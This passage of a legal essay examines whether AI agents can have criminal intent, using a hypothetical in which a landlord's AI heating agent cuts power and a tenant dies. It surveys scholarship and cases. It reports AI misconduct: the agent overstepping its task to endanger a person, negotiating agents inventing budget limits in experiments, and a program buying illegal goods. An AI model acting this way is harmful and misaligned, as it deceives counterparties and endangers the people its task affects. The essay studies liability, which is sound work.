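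Ayres and Balkin take their detailed examples from defamation and copyright. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for malice in a chatbot that invents a list of crimes. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training material, testing the system and filtering its output, much as a court would ask about a badly designed machine. A person who prompts a chatbot to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, would still have actual malice, because people have intentions.

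For the landlord, we would ask whether a reasonable person would have let an AI agent control the heating in an occupied flat without setting a minimum temperature. This is a good question if the tenant's family is claiming compensation, but not if the charge is murder, because even gross carelessness is not enough for murder under the Model Penal Code or the *Woollin* test. Ayres and Balkin never apply their rules to homicide, but the rules are general enough to cover it. Taken literally, they could make the landlord a murderer even if she had never thought about the tenant's health.

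Their argument about liberty doesn't support going that far. They insist that responsibility falls on the people behind a program, and people can go to prison. A landlord who could be convicted of murder for a mistake about software might well avoid a safe heating controller.

The proposal assumes that we can describe a harm without mentioning anyone's intention and then attach a different standard of fault to it. Holton can accept this for a death, since killing is not an intentional-action concept. He would object only if we called the result murder. Replacing an intention to kill with unreasonable behaviour produces a different wrong, and legislators should give it a different name.

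#### Outward signs of purpose

Gervais and Nay think Ayres and Balkin underestimate how far the law already goes in attributing intent without examining an inner state. Nay founded a company that builds AI agents for legal and compliance work, so he has a commercial interest in how the law treats such agents.

Gervais and Nay describe legal intent as a tool for assigning responsibility. Their main example from contract law is *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because the buyer could reasonably have taken him seriously, whatever he had privately intended. On their approach, a court can similarly treat an AI system's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the system has a mind.

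They propose five factors that make this more appropriate:

- The system chooses its own means or starts doing things without human control.
- It keeps pursuing a goal when something gets in the way.
- Its design leads people to trust it or rely on it.
- Even its designers can't explain how it reached its decision.
- It operates in a risky setting, such as healthcare, or deals with vulnerable people.

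Only the first two are evidence of a purpose. The landlord's agent cut off the power after the tenant plugged in an electric fire, which suggests the agent was not just trying to save gas. But if nobody can explain why the heating went off, that is no reason to think the agent meant to turn it off. It may be a good reason to make the landlord or the developer pay, since they chose to use a system that nobody understands. Calling the harm "intentional" for that reason would only be a way of deciding who should bear the loss, not a description of what the agent did.

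Gervais and Nay tested for persistence by asking an AI agent to set up a server and then sabotaging its work, for example with missing software and blocked files. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, pairs of agents used tactics that nobody had suggested, including invented budget limits. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human guidance. Independent replication would be useful.

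Gervais and Nay are much more cautious about criminal law. They refuse to attribute a guilty mind to a machine, because punishment makes sense only for someone who can be blamed. They treat the experiments as evidence of what people should expect. A company that knows its agents will work around obstacles should expect one to do so in a hospital, and it may have been reckless if it released the agent there without proper safeguards. If it avoided testing the agent so as not to learn about the danger, a court may treat it as having known. They also suggest offences for exposing people to unjustifiable danger by releasing a badly controlled system, even if nobody is hurt.

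The landlord's legal responsibility does not depend on the factoring view. The court considers her state of mind together with her own conduct, because it asks what she knew when she put the agent in charge of the building. Since nobody was trying to kill the tenant, the court also does not have to decide whether he died according to anyone's plan.

But their general account of intent does not fit murder very well. They emphasise that courts usually infer intent from behaviour, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in *Morissette v United States* (1952), but this does not mean that intent consists of behaviour. Outward signs of agreement were enough by themselves in the farm sale, whereas in a murder trial outward signs of an intention are evidence, which the defence can answer by showing that the defendant had something else in mind.

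#### Punishing the machine

In 2015, a program called Random Darknet Shopper spent $100 in bitcoin each week at an online market for an art project. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a Swiss gallery exhibited. The police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the drug. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use the case to introduce a harder, hypothetical one, in which a program buys necessities for student rooms. It learns from users that other websites are cheaper and that people disagree about what counts as a necessity, and it then buys Ecstasy in a way that its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

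Abbott and Sarch call this a Hard AI Crime if no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. The tenant's death could be one too, if the landlord and the agent's developers had all taken proper care. Abbott and Sarch ask whether the law could then hold the AI system itself criminally liable.

Hallevy had already argued that there is no reason not to hold an AI system liable for an offence if it satisfies every element, "both external and internal". This is a very simple form of the factoring view, and it has the usual problem that an agent that planned to kill the tenant might cause his death by accident before carrying out the plan. Hallevy could require a suitable connection between the plan and the death, but describing that connection is no easier when the agent is a machine than when it is a person.

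Abbott and Sarch consider three ways to deal with the requirement of a guilty mind. The law could attribute someone else's state of mind to the AI system, as it does with companies, rely on strict liability, which does not require a guilty mind, or look for a mental element in the AI system itself. In the tenant's case, there may be no human intention to kill for the law to attribute. Using strict liability to convict the agent of murder would change the definition of murder. To convict the agent of murder as now defined, a court would therefore have to look for the agent's own intention, perhaps using something like Ward and colleagues' test.

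Abbott and Sarch decide against punishing AI systems. They think punishment could deter some harm and express society's condemnation. But it could also cause confusion and encourage demands for AI rights, and it would require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps together with broader civil liability.

Rejecting the factoring view would not settle whether a machine can be guilty. Even if murder is more than a plan and a death, an AI agent might be able to commit it as a person can. Holton's view gives no reason to think that only people can commit murder.

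#### Designing agents to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. It warns that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if people did them. This comparison with people is easy to apply to speeding, which is illegal whatever the driver had in mind, but harder to apply to murder, which depends on the killer's state of mind. If a tenant dies because a caretaker turned off the heating, the caretaker might be a murderer, a careless employee or an innocent man following a safety procedure. To decide what an AI agent may do, its designers would have to specify which of these people it resembles. They could avoid the problem by forbidding the agent to do anything that risks a death, but this rule would be much broader than the law of murder.

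### What courts and legislators have done

In 2025, a federal court in Florida considered *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy who took his own life after becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool and that its output was protected speech, but the court refused to treat the case as only a dispute about speech. As Gervais and Nay explain, the claim was that the company had designed and released a dangerous product without enough protection for vulnerable users. Nobody had to show that the chatbot intended harm, and the court did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. The court ruled before any trial of the facts.

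A Canadian tribunal took a similarly practical approach when it held an airline liable for false information that its chatbot had given a customer. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, uses the decision to argue that a chatbot's words should be judged by how a reasonable person would understand them, not by whether an intention lies behind them. This works for promises and advice, where the harm comes from someone relying on the words, but the tenant's death does not depend on how he interpreted anything.

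Legislators have also written rules that don't depend on a program's state of mind. Under a Connecticut statute, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed their actions. Colorado's 2024 AI law imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers of high-risk systems. A bill introduced in the United States Senate in December 2023 dealt with breaches of securities law involving AI. It would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind and made people liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

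Linking a person's conduct to the harm may be a bigger problem in practice than the program's state of mind. The European Commission proposed, then withdrew, a directive that would have let courts presume causation in some AI cases unless the defendant rebutted it. Developers may also argue that they couldn't have foreseen a harm because their agent caused it in such a novel or obscure way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility.

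*Michael* gives that argument some support, since the mother was guilty even though the poison reached her baby by a route she had not expected. But she intended the death, whereas a developer who intended no harm can be negligent only if he should have guarded against some danger. It may be enough that he should have realised that an agent in charge of the heating could leave somebody dangerously cold. He doesn't have to predict that the agent will do this by cutting off the power in response to an electric heater.
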